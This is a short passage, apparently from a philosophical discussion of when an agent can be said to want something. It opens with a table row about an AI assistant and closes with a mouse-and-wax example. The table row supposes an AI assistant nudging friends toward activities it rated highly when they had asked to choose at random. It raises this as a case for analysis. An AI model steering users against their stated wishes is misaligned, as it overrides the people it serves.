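| GPT-5.5, as the Assistant, wants the friends to do the activities it rated highly | Wanting to choose at random, as they asked | Choices between two leisure activities | Its ratings mean the same in both conversations | Whether it is acting on its own taste or for the friends' good |

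Interpretationists and representationalists can both accept statements in this form. An interpretationist would say that wanting is nothing more than such a claim continuing to hold as we widen the range of situations and add alternatives. A representationalist would treat the same results as evidence of an internal state, and would withdraw the claim if no such state were found.

The last column also suggests a next step. Suppose we put wax that smells of cheese at one end of the corridor and odourless cheese at the other. A mouse that goes to the wax may want only the smell, or may have mistaken the wax for food. To find out which, we would have to let it taste the wax and then repeat the experiment.
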